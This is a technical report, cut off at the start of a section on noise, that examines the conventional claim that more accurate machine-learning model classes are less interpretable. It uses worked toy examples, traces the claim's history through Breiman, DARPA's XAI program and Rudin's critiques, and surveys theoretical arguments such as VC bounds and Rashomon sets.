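# Accuracy and interpretability across machine-learning model classes: the conventional ordering and the evidence

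## What does the conventional ordering claim?

Machine learning builds predictors from examples. A program takes past cases with known outcomes, such as patients with or without heart disease, and adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as its form allows. The user then applies the model to new cases. Models of the same form make up a model class. People often choose between classes based on accuracy, meaning how good the predictions are, and interpretability, meaning how well a person can follow the steps from the inputs to the prediction.

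The conventional ordering places five model classes on a single falling curve, with performance on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. It ranks deep neural networks as the most accurate and the hardest to explain, followed by ensembles (models that combine many smaller models), support vector machines, decision trees, and finally linear models, the least accurate and the easiest to explain. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) merged this version from several published ones in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* The published versions differ in spacing and detail but largely agree on the order. An undated Harvard EPS-210 course page, *The Flexibility–Interpretability Tradeoff*, presents the underlying idea as a "fundamental tradeoff", and the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) puts interpretability on a "downwards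 slope" wherever better performance comes from more complexity.

The usual argument is that deep networks' decision processes are hard to put into human terms because an automated procedure sets their many parameters, whereas decision trees and linear classifiers use explicit rules or inputs that people designed. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) reasons in roughly this way. How far the argument holds depends on how each model class processes an input.

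### One table, five model classes

Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, where each column is a named quantity such as age or income. A widely used example is the *Heart Disease* dataset in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) archive, which has 13 inputs and a diagnosis for each of 303 patients. The invented table below has the same form but is small enough to work through by hand.

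| Patient | Age | Highest heart rate in an exercise test | Chest pain during exercise | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 110 | yes | yes |
| B | 58 | 125 | yes | yes |
| C | 45 | 170 | no | no |
| D | 61 | 165 | no | no |
| E | 67 | 155 | no | yes |
| F | 41 | 150 | yes | no |
| G | 60 | 145 | no | ? |

A **linear model** multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are 0.1 per year of age, −0.05 per beat per minute of heart rate and 1 for chest pain, with a constant of 1.5. Patient G then scores 0.1 × 60 − 0.05 × 145 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.25. For yes-or-no outcomes the standard linear model is logistic regression, which turns a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). G's probability is 56%, so the model predicts heart disease. Anyone can see from the weights that ten more years of age raise the score as much as 20 fewer beats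 per minute do. The model is also rigid, since a year of age adds the same amount to the score at 40 as at 70, whatever the heart rate.

A **decision tree** classifies each patient with a series of yes-or-no questions. In one tree that fits the table, the first question is whether the patient's heart rate is below 138. If it is, the tree predicts disease (A and B). If not, the next question is whether the patient is over 64. The tree predicts disease for patients who are (E) and no disease for those who aren't (C, D and F). It predicts no disease for patient G, who is 60 and has a heart rate of 145. In this tree, age matters only for patients with a high heart rate, a pattern that the weighted sum above cannot express.

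A **support vector machine** compares the new patient with stored ones. Its score for a new case *x*, as scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* (part of the manual of a widely used software library) sets it out, is

$$f(x) = \sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,K(x_i, x) + b$$

Here *K* measures the similarity between the new patient and stored patient *i*, *y* is +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, *α* is a weight from training, and *b* is a constant. The sign of the total gives the class. Only the support vectors, which are the patients on or near the boundary between the classes or on the wrong side of it, have weights above zero. In a table this small, all six patients can be support vectors with equal weights. With a common similarity measure that falls from 1 towards 0 as distance increases, and with the columns on comparable scales, G has a similarity of 0.69 to E, 0.60 to D, 0.36 to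 B and at most 0.15 to each of the others. The similarities add up to 1.18 for the sick patients and 0.85 for the healthy ones, so with *b* at zero the prediction is heart disease. The model does not directly produce a probability, and it has no weight for age.

That last point depends on the choice of *K*. With a linear *K*, the sum reduces to one weight per column, just as in a linear model. Critics usually complain that support vector machines are hard to visualise or explain when there are many inputs, but *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) objects that the same is true of linear regression.

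The fourth class, ensembles, has two main members on tabular data. A **random forest** averages many decision trees, perhaps hundreds. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, so some patients appear twice and others not at all. The software can also restrict each question to a random subset of the columns. Even with six patients, different samples can produce different trees. If the sample misses only E, one question about heart rate separates the sick from the healthy, and the tree classifies G as healthy. If it misses only D, one question about age separates them, with a cut at about 52, and the tree classifies G as sick. Because the trees err in different ways, averaging cancels some of their errors.

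**Gradient-boosted trees** are built one after another, and their outputs are added together. Half of the known patients are sick, so everyone starts with a probability of 50%, which is a score of zero. The first tree is fitted to the errors of that guess, which are +0.5 for each sick patient and −0.5 for each healthy one. It splits on heart rate, adding 0.5 to the score below 138 beats per minute and subtracting 0.25 above. The largest remaining error is for patient E, who is sick despite a high heart rate. A second tree splits at age 62, adding 0.47 for older patients and subtracting 0.23 for the rest. Patient G ends with a score of −0.48, which is a 38% probability of being sick. Real software usually uses many more trees and makes a smaller adjustment with each. According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a person can interpret one tree by looking at it, but not hundreds.

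A **deep neural network** passes the row through several layers. Each layer computes many different weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. For the table above, a modest network with two inner layers of 64 units would have 4,481 adjustable numbers, compared with four in the linear model. Readers can inspect all of them, but none has a meaning like "per year of age". In larger networks a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, says a person has no chance of following the exact path from input to output.

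### Accuracy

The linear model, the single tree, the support vector machine and the two boosted trees all classify patients A to F correctly. For patient G, the linear model and the support vector machine predict disease, while the single tree and the boosted trees do not. Correct predictions for the known patients therefore do not show which model will be right about a new one, so accuracy in machine learning means performance on unseen data. To measure it, the analyst sets some cases aside, trains the model on the others, and compares its predictions for the held-out cases with the actual outcomes.

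The simplest of several measures of predictive performance is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly, which many papers call "accuracy". A useless model can score high on this measure. If 5% of patients are sick, a model that classifies every patient as healthy is right 95% of the time.

A common alternative is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google defines it as the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a test set of two sick and three healthy patients contains six sick-healthy pairs. If the model gives the sick patient the higher risk in five of them, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The model that declares everyone healthy also gets 0.5, because it ranks no patient above another.

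When the outcome is a quantity, such as blood pressure, the task is called regression, and accuracy is measured by the size of the errors. Misses of 2 and 10 points give a mean absolute error of 6 and a mean squared error of 52. Squaring makes large misses count for more, so the choice of measure can change which model ranks first. An average can also hide where the errors occur. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Interpretable machine learning* that a model's errors may fall mostly on one class of cases.

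### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

A model is interpretable if its own form lets a person follow how it reaches a prediction. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce an example, a list of seven if-then statements for estimating the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The first statement assigns a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side. A doctor can apply the whole list without a computer. Interpretability comes in degrees. Molnar distinguishes models that a person can grasp entirely, models with readable parts, such as the individual weights in a regression with hundreds of inputs, and models that are readable only one prediction at a time. Molnar would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any.

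A model can be a "black box" because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret, as Cynthia Rudin explained in a 2019 paper. A commercial risk score with five weights is a black box only because it is secret, so publishing it would let people understand it, but publishing the 4,481 numbers of the network above would not help much. Unless otherwise noted, "black box" below means a model that is too complicated to understand.

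A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method produces after training. One widely used method, SHAP, splits a prediction into a contribution from each input. For a linear model this takes only arithmetic. The average score of patients A to F is 0.29. Compared with that average, G's age adds 0.42, heart rate adds 0.04 and the absence of chest pain subtracts 0.50, which gives G's score of 0.25. So even in the simplest class, as Molnar points out, there is no clear division between reading a model and explaining it afterwards. For a deep network, producing such a list takes further calculation, and the list may represent the network badly. Murdoch and colleagues use the term "descriptive accuracy" for how well an explanation represents the model, to distinguish it from the accuracy of the predictions.

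Researchers define "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from 13 works, some of which treat the two terms as synonyms. Rudin keeps "interpretable" for models with a constrained form, and "explanation" for a second model that imitates a black box. David Broniatowski nearly reverses this. He defines an explanation as a description of the mechanism behind an output, and an interpretation as what the output means to its user. From here on, this report uses "interpretability" for a property of the model's own form, and "explainability" for how well people understand a model's outputs, with or without a post-hoc explanation. It notes where a study uses either word differently.

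Analysts can compute prediction error directly because they know the true outcomes. For interpretability, the horizontal axis, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, find no such ground truth and no straightforward way to quantify it. Anyone who places a model class on that axis first has to decide what to measure and which people to measure it with.

### Four claims in one curve

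A reader can take at least four different claims from the picture:

- (a) The classes rank by accuracy in the order shown, from deep networks down to linear models.
- (b) They rank by interpretability in the reverse order.
- (c) On any given problem, more interpretability can be had only by giving up accuracy. This is the strict tradeoff.
- (d) The single most accurate model for a problem is usually a black box.

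Each claim needs different evidence, and the following sections assess them separately. Testing claim (a) requires benchmarks that run many models on many datasets. Testing claim (b) requires studies of people, and the claim also assumes that a model's readability depends on its class rather than its size. If doctors found a short list of similar past patients easier to follow than a column of weights, support vector machines and linear models would swap places on the horizontal axis, but the accuracy ranking would not change.

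Claims (a) and (b) can both be true while (c) is false, because they describe how classes compare over many problems and (c) is about every problem. If a hospital fits a linear model and a deep network to the same records, and each is right about 84% of new patients, the hospital loses no accuracy by choosing the linear model, even if networks win on most other datasets. One such case is enough to refute (c) read literally, so it is more useful to ask how often such cases occur and how large the accuracy gap is in the others. Some authors who describe a tradeoff claim much less than (c). Murdoch and colleagues write only that simple models can "sometimes" predict less well on complex datasets.

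Claim (d) is weaker than (c) because it concerns only which model ranks first. If black boxes ranked first on 90 problems out of 100, each time by a tenth of a percentage point, (d) would be true, but most users could ignore the difference.

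## Where did the ordering come from, and was it ever tested?

The claim that accurate models are hard to interpret was in print well before anyone plotted the five model classes on a curve. Its best-known early statement is in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) by Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped develop decision trees and random forests. Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume that a known kind of formula, such as a linear regression, generated the data, and they estimate its parameters. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and argued for the second.

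### Breiman's letter grades

Breiman treated simplicity and interpretability as the same thing. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better.

Breiman supported the prediction grades with data, comparing single trees with forests on ten datasets, most of them from the UCI archive. For the five smaller datasets, he held out a random tenth of the rows, trained both models on the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The larger ones came with separate test sets.

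| Dataset | Inputs | Single tree, % wrong | Random forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 9 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 35 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 36 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 60 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

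The forest made fewer errors than the tree in all ten comparisons, but the margins varied widely. The reduction was nearly 75% on the letters data and about 4% on the diabetes data. On the shuttle data, the tree misclassified nine of 14,500 cases and the forest misclassified one.

The interpretability grades rest on much less evidence. Breiman supports the A+ for trees with an anecdote from a study of delays in criminal courts. He had shown a large decision tree to an audience of Colorado judges, and one of its splits identified District N as slower than the rest. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another that the people there had been "dragging their feet". The remark suggests that the judge understood one split, but it doesn't show that the judge could follow the whole tree. Breiman supports the F for forests only by arguing that tracing a vote among 100 trees would be a Herculean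 task.

Breiman's accuracy ranking also differs from the conventional ordering at the top. An earlier project, Statlog, had compared 18 classifiers, including neural networks. The forest beat them all on the four Statlog datasets that Breiman used. On the handwritten digits, however, a neural network that engineers had tailored to the task got 5.1% wrong, against 6.2% for the forest. Breiman also wrote that support vector machines had proved more accurate than neural networks. So the essay supports placing ensembles above single trees, but the top position of deep networks must come from later experience.

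Breiman's claim was also weaker than the strict tradeoff. He wrote that accuracy "generally" requires more complex methods and that simple functions don't make the *most* accurate predictors, which is close to claim (d). He advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the result.

### From flexibility to accuracy

Herm and colleagues, who reviewed the published versions of the curve, trace the comparison to a 2013 textbook, *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*, by James, Witten, Hastie and Tibshirani. Its chart plots interpretability against flexibility, which is the range of shapes a method can fit. The chart is a sketch, and the positions on it are not based on measurements.

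Relabeling the chart's flexibility axis "accuracy" assumes that extra flexibility always improves predictions, but it can make them worse. *Trade-Off*, an undated course page that teaches the chart, warns that very flexible methods can overfit, picking up accidental patterns in the training data that new cases don't share. The textbook demonstrates this with simulated data. Linear regression predicts new cases much better than a highly flexible curve when the true relationship is close to a straight line, but does very badly when the relationship is strongly curved. In both situations, as flexibility increases, the error on the training data falls steadily, while the error on new data falls and then rises again.

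Later authors did rename the tradeoff. According to Herm and colleagues, the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Arrieta and others, compares accuracy with interpretability, and other papers compare accuracy with explainability. Herm and colleagues regard all of these as the same tradeoff under different names. But both pairs of terms were in use earlier than their summary suggests. Breiman set accuracy against interpretability twelve years before the textbook, and a US government agency was using accuracy and explainability three years before the survey.

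### The DARPA chart

That agency was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. On 10 August 2016 it invited proposals for a program on explainable AI. The call, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It adds that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are often less accurate. The passage has no supporting citations, and the call's reference list includes neither Breiman's essay nor the 2013 textbook.

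The call instead gives a short history. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and they could print out their steps. They were also expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. The methods that succeeded form their own internal representations, and they include support vector machines, random forests and deep networks.

The slides for a meeting with applicants the next day, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, include a chart of the tradeoff. The vertical axis is prediction accuracy and the horizontal axis is "Explainability (notional)", meaning that the positions are illustrative. The chart has 15 labels, many of them for kinds of probabilistic model that the five-class version leaves out. Linear models, which are at the bottom of the conventional ordering, have no label of their own. Another slide, a diagram of the program's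 structure, contains a small plot of learning performance against "explanation effectiveness". The call includes a diagram of the same structure, so this plot is probably the picture that critics later reproduced.

The move from "interpretability" to "explainability" also changes the claim. Adding a good explanation to a deep network's output leaves the network's form unchanged but may help users understand it better, which would move it to the right on DARPA's axis. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" partly because of its interest in the psychology of explanation. They added that measuring an explanation's effectiveness requires experiments with people, to test whether it satisfies users, gives them an accurate idea of the system, helps them with a task and leads them to trust the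 system when they should. DARPA had run no such experiments when it drew the chart.

### What the published versions have in common

Herm and colleagues list seven classification schemes from 2018 to 2020 and call them all subjective. The schemes largely agree on the order of the model classes, but some divide the classes more finely, and some put certain classes much closer together in performance than an evenly spaced curve implies. Herm and colleagues ran their own user experiments because nobody had yet validated the schemes on real data for specific applications or checked them with end users. Researchers nevertheless regularly cited the schemes as a reason to study explainable AI.

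| Source | Performance axis | Other axis | Data behind the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breiman, 2001 | prediction | interpretability | error rates for trees and forests; none on readers |
| James and colleagues, 2013 | flexibility | interpretability | none |
| DARPA slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016 | prediction accuracy | explainability ("notional") | none |
| Gunning and Aha, 2019 | learning performance | explainability | none ("notional graph") |
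| Survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2019 | accuracy | interpretability | none |
| Herm and colleagues, 2022 | performance | explainability | earlier schemes, merged |

Close agreement among the seven schemes would be stronger evidence if their authors had reached it independently, but at least two appear to come from DARPA. One is by Gunning, who managed the DARPA program. The other is in a paper by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who reproduced DARPA's figure to criticize it.

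### Rudin's objections

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin objects that the plot of accuracy against interpretability is not based on data and that neither axis has a scale. The plot looks like the result of an experiment that ran several algorithms on one dataset, and Rudin asks what that experiment could have been.

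Rudin doubts that anyone would think it fair to judge interpretable models by comparing CART, a standard method for growing decision trees that dates from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. An analyst can also manufacture a falling curve by removing parts of a complex model until it is both simpler and worse. This curve compares the model with damaged copies of itself and does not show how well the best simple model would do.

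The picture also seems to be based on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts study a model's results, find faults in the data, repair them and train again. An interpretable model makes the faults easier to find, so it can end up more accurate. Rudin's example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included free-text trouble tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the models and reworking the data brought significant improvements, and the most accurate predictors were sparse models, which use only a few inputs.

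In slides for a later talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calls the picture "phony baloney" and asks whether it assumes a fixed measure of accuracy and whether DARPA is talking about explaining black boxes. The choice of measure matters in the talk's own credit data, where the best black box was a set of boosted trees by the share of correct predictions and a small neural network by AUC. If DARPA is talking about explaining black boxes, the horizontal axis mixes models that people can read with models that come with a separate explanation.

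These objections rule out the picture as evidence, but they don't show that the ordering is wrong. The grid project is a single case, reported by a participant, and the paper gives no figure for the improvement. Breiman's ten comparisons still stand, although the single trees in them were CART trees, which Rudin considers a poor stand-in for interpretable models. Rudin's own claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful columns, where Rudin finds that complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well after preprocessing. Rudin acknowledges deep learning's "major performance gains" in computer vision and accepts that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, but had not met one in health care, criminal justice, energy or finance.

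### A summary of experience or a reason for research

DARPA's chart is easier to defend as a rough summary of what researchers had seen by 2016. The call includes the word "often", the slides include "notional", and Gunning and Aha write only that there "seems to be" a tension. The program also targeted problems where deep learning was strong. Its two test areas were classifying events in multimedia data, such as images and video, and controlling simulated autonomous systems. On this interpretation, later readers made the mistake of applying a summary of experience with images to tabular data about patients or borrowers.

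The chart can also be read as a reason to fund research. In its slides, DARPA places a "new approach" beside the curve, meant to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. It anticipates funding 8 to 12 teams, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA would have had little reason to pay for this if it had been convinced that the tradeoff was strict. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of other surveys, likewise lists the tradeoff as one of four open challenges, drawn from a 2019 introduction by Gunning and others. Still, DARPA did expect interpretable models to lose some accuracy, and its call recommends funding them "even if their performance is less than optimal".

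The same call included plans for something close to a test of the curve. A government evaluator was to give the teams the same problems and measure how accurate their models were and how effective their explanations were. The evaluator would also run existing methods on those problems as a baseline. The results would have provided values for both axes of the curve for several kinds of model on the same tasks.

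It didn't happen in that form. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, explains that a variety of approaches across many domains came to seem more valuable than a common set of problems. The program's user studies had about 12,700 participants, but the evaluators' scoring system rated how well each team had designed its study. The retrospective contains no measured version of the curve.

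Gunning and colleagues return to the tension between performance and explainability in softer terms. They write that the program "assumed" this tension, consistent with research results at the time, and then found evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggest that training a system to produce explanations as well as predictions gives it extra feedback, which can help it learn better representations of the world, though they add that this may not be true in all cases. The finding counts against a strict tradeoff, but it concerns systems that learn to explain themselves and doesn't show whether a decision tree or a linear model can perform as well as a deep network.

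### The ordering after DARPA

Policy writers have since repeated the tradeoff, usually without citing a source. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, discusses Britain's pandemic exam-grading algorithm in the Brookings commentary *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. She asserts that larger and more complex models generally perform better and are harder to understand, and that machine learning will often be more useful in complex policy areas "the more of a black box it is", but she cites no study for either claim. She concludes that accountability will almost always have to come from monitoring after the fact. That conclusion depends heavily on the tradeoff, because it would not follow if a readable model did the job equally well.

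Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, re-examined Breiman's dilemma after 25 years of growth in computing power and summarised it as the claim that algorithmic models "must be complex in order to be accurate". That is stronger than Breiman's own claim, which he qualified with "generally", and his data could not have established it. His ten comparisons show that a single tree grown by one method is less accurate than a forest, but they don't show whether a more accurate tree or other readable model exists for the same data.

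## Does interpretability have to cost accuracy in theory?

Theory can partly answer the question Breiman's data left open, because it gives limits on what a restricted class of models can do.

The best argument for a tradeoff takes one line. Let *H* be all the models that an analyst is willing to consider, and *H_I* the interpretable ones among them. Every model in *H_I* is also in *H*, so

$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H_I} R(h)$$

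where *R(h)* is the share of future cases that model *h* gets wrong. The best interpretable model can't beat the best model overall. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, start from this inequality, and its attraction for them is that it needs no definition of interpretability. Whoever decides which models count as interpretable, and on whatever grounds, the decision removes options, and removing options never lowers a minimum.

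The argument is correct, but it shows only that the best interpretable model in *H* is at most as accurate as the best model in *H* overall, not that it must be less accurate. If one of the best models in *H* is interpretable, restricting the choice to interpretable models does not reduce accuracy.

It also concerns the best model in each class, measured on all future cases. An analyst can't select that model directly and has to choose one that fits a finite dataset well, which may be less accurate on future cases than the best one in the class.

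Finally, the argument applies only when one model class contains the other, which is true of few pairs in the conventional ordering. A single tree is a forest of one, and a linear model is a neural network without hidden layers. But neither decision trees nor linear models contain the other. A tree's output changes in steps, so no finite tree can reproduce a steady slope, and no weighted sum of age and heart rate can make age matter only for patients with a high heart rate, as a tree can. The inequality therefore gives no reason to rank trees above linear models. Nor does it give one to rank networks above forests. If models can grow without limit, the inequality distinguishes even fewer classes. Decision trees can approximate practically any pattern, as Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, and so can large networks. Their best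 possible errors are then the same, and any remaining differences come from model size and the amount of data.

### Learning from a finite table

The error of a trained model on new cases has three parts:

$$\text{test error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error}$$

Irreducible error comes from the problem itself. If 20% of patients with exactly the same row of data turn out to be sick, even a perfect model will be wrong about one in five of them. Approximation error is the further loss from using the best model in the class instead of the best conceivable one. Estimation error is the loss from picking the wrong model within the class, because the training table is only a sample. (Dziugaite and colleagues use two parts, counting irreducible error as approximation error.)

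The inequality above covers only the approximation error. Restricting the class can raise that error but usually lowers the estimation error, since a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. The invented percentages below show both effects.

| Class | Training rows | Irreducible | Approximation | Estimation | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 500 | 15 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
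| Interpretable | 500 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Large | 50,000 | 15 | 1 | 0.6 | 16.6 |
| Interpretable | 50,000 | 15 | 3 | 0.1 | 18.1 |

With 500 rows, the interpretable class is more accurate by three points, even though the best model in the large class is two points better than the best interpretable model. With 50,000 rows, the large class is more accurate. The table assumes that estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so a hundred times the data cuts it to a tenth. Under that assumption, the two classes tie at about 3,100 rows.

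The square root comes from a standard result that Dziugaite and colleagues apply to interpretability. For an analyst who picks the model with the fewest training errors, estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error anywhere in the class. With high probability, that gap is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{VC dimension}}{\text{number of rows}}}$$

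The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, which is four for a linear model with three inputs. An interpretable subset never has a higher VC dimension than the whole class. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that interpretability can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on which part of the error changes more.

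When a large model class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of rows, which is much faster than in inverse proportion to the square root. If a deep network can get almost every case right and no interpretable model can, the network may need little data to become more accurate than the interpretable models.

An analyst can't use these bounds to predict how much accuracy an interpretable model will lose, because they are worst cases and nobody knows the approximation error of a model class before trying it. Seminar slides by the appliedAI Institute, *An accuracy-interpretability tradeoff?*, present the same derivation and describe the result as "not very informative".

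### Two small problems with opposite winners

Two toy problems with yes-or-no inputs show how much approximation error depends on the problem as well as the model class. Both are free of noise, so a perfect score is possible.

In one problem, the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on, and the four combinations are equally likely. A linear rule predicts "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero. To classify every case correctly, it needs positive scores for the two cases where only one input is on, and those scores add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. It also needs scores of zero or less when both inputs are off and when both are on, and those scores add up to the same total. The total can't be both positive and at most zero, so every linear rule gets at least one case wrong. Its highest possible accuracy is 75%, which it can reach by predicting "yes" whenever at least one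 input is on. A decision tree that splits on one input and then the other classifies every case correctly with four leaves.

The other problem has nine inputs, and the outcome is "yes" when most of them are on. A linear rule with equal weights is exact, because it counts the inputs that are on and predicts "yes" if there are at least five. Each path through a tree depends on which inputs are on, not just how many. An exact tree can predict "yes" only after finding five inputs on, so it needs a separate leaf for each of the 126 ways to have exactly five on. It needs another 126 leaves for the ways to have exactly five off, so the smallest exact tree has 252 leaves. A tree that uses the majority of only five of the inputs needs 20 leaves, but it is right just 79% of the time if all combinations are equally likely.

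No fixed ranking of linear models and trees is right for both problems, because which class is both simple and accurate depends on the problem. On the two-input problem, a linear model loses 25 points of accuracy, while a four-leaf tree loses none. On the nine-input problem, the linear model is the one that loses none.

The choice of columns matters just as much. If the analyst adds a column recording whether the two inputs differ, a linear rule solves the two-input problem. Adding a count of the inputs that are on lets a two-leaf tree solve the nine-input problem. The training method matters too. CART, the tree-growing method used in Breiman's comparisons, chooses one split at a time. On the two-input problem, splitting first on either input does no better than guessing, so a version of CART that stops when a split brings no immediate gain never finds the four-leaf tree.

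How large a tree has to be in general is the subject of Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*. They fix a target, such as the predictions of a neural network, and a set of simple questions that a tree may ask. Provided that the questions really are simple (they must have a finite VC dimension), exactly one of three things is true:

- No tree built from those questions gets arbitrarily close to the target on every possible population of cases.
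- Trees can get arbitrarily close, but no formula based on the desired accuracy limits how deep they must be.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

Their example is a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The target is "yes" for points inside the disc. If the tree can test only a point's height, it fails, because points inside and outside the disc can have the same height. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can trace the edge as finely as necessary, but it is likely to need more lines the more the cases are concentrated near the edge. If a ring of fixed width around the disc is always empty, a polygon with a fixed number of sides, drawn within the ring, separates the points perfectly.

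The theorem rules out a gradual trade-off in which each small gain in accuracy always requires a predictable increase in depth. But a tree of fixed depth can still be hard to read. The nine-input problem belongs to the fixed-depth case, since no path needs more than nine questions, yet its exact tree has 252 leaves. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how an analyst would find the tree or how much data that would take.

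### Many good models

In a different line of theory, researchers try to show, before searching for one, that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist. They start from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect after the film in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Rudin and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on credit records released by the scoring company FICO, and six of them classified between 72% and 74% of test cases correctly. Among these six, the boosted trees relied most on an external risk score, while logistic regression relied most on how much of their revolving credit applicants were using.

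The Rashomon set contains all models in a chosen class whose error is within a small margin *θ* of the best one:

$$\{\, f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

Here *F* is the class, *L̂* is the error on the training data and *f̂* is the model with the lowest training error. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. If a class has 100,000 models, the best one is wrong 20% of the time and 1,000 are wrong at most 21% of the time, then the ratio for a margin of one percentage point is 1%.

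According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that this becomes unlikely when the set is large.

The easiest version of Semenova, Rudin and Parr's argument treats the simple models as a random draw from the complex class. If 1% of the 100,000 models in that class are good, a random 526 of them will almost certainly include at least one good model. The one that does best on the training data then has an error close to that of the best model in the whole class. With 10,000 rows, the allowance for sampling luck is less than 2.5 points in either direction, on top of the margin. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the draw must contain 5,156 models to be as sure of including a good one. They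 concede that nobody picks simple models at random. Small trees have a particular structure, which may or may not suit the problem.

Their more realistic version replaces the random draw with two assumptions. The first is that small changes in a model's predictions cause only small changes in its error. The second is that the simple class "covers" the complex one, meaning that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance *δ*. The Rashomon set can be pictured as a region filled with as many non-overlapping balls of radius *δ* as will fit. Each ball contains a simple model, so a larger region contains more simple models.

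The covering assumption can be enough to prove that a simple, accurate model exists. Suppose that for every good network there is a small tree that gives the same answer in 97% of cases. Then the tree closest to the best network can be at most three points less accurate, however few good networks there are. If that loss is acceptable, the size of the Rashomon set indicates only how many simple, accurate models there are, and so how easy they may be to find. If the loss is too large, size also matters for existence, because a region of good models wide enough to contain a whole ball guarantees a simple model inside the margin.

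A large Rashomon set doesn't help if the cover fails. Many thousands of deep trees solve the two-input problem, because an analyst can add irrelevant splits on other columns without changing any prediction. All of these trees are in the Rashomon set, but no linear rule comes within 25 points of their accuracy.

Whether covers exist in practice depends on the pair of model classes. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for trees by citing a theorem that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. The theorem is true, but the single tree may be too large to read. Nine one-question trees, each adding or subtracting one point, solve the nine-input problem exactly, and the equivalent single tree is the one with 252 leaves. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are not simple to verify for the methods and datasets that people use.

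They also offer evidence that doesn't depend on the proof, from 52 datasets in the UCI archive. They fitted increasingly complex model classes to each dataset, using trees of increasing depth for 38 of them and polynomials of increasing degree for the other 14. In all 52, the best training error fell at first, while the Rashomon ratio grew or stayed about the same. Beyond a certain complexity, the ratio shrank and larger classes hardly fitted even the training data any better.

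### Does noise remove the tradeoff?

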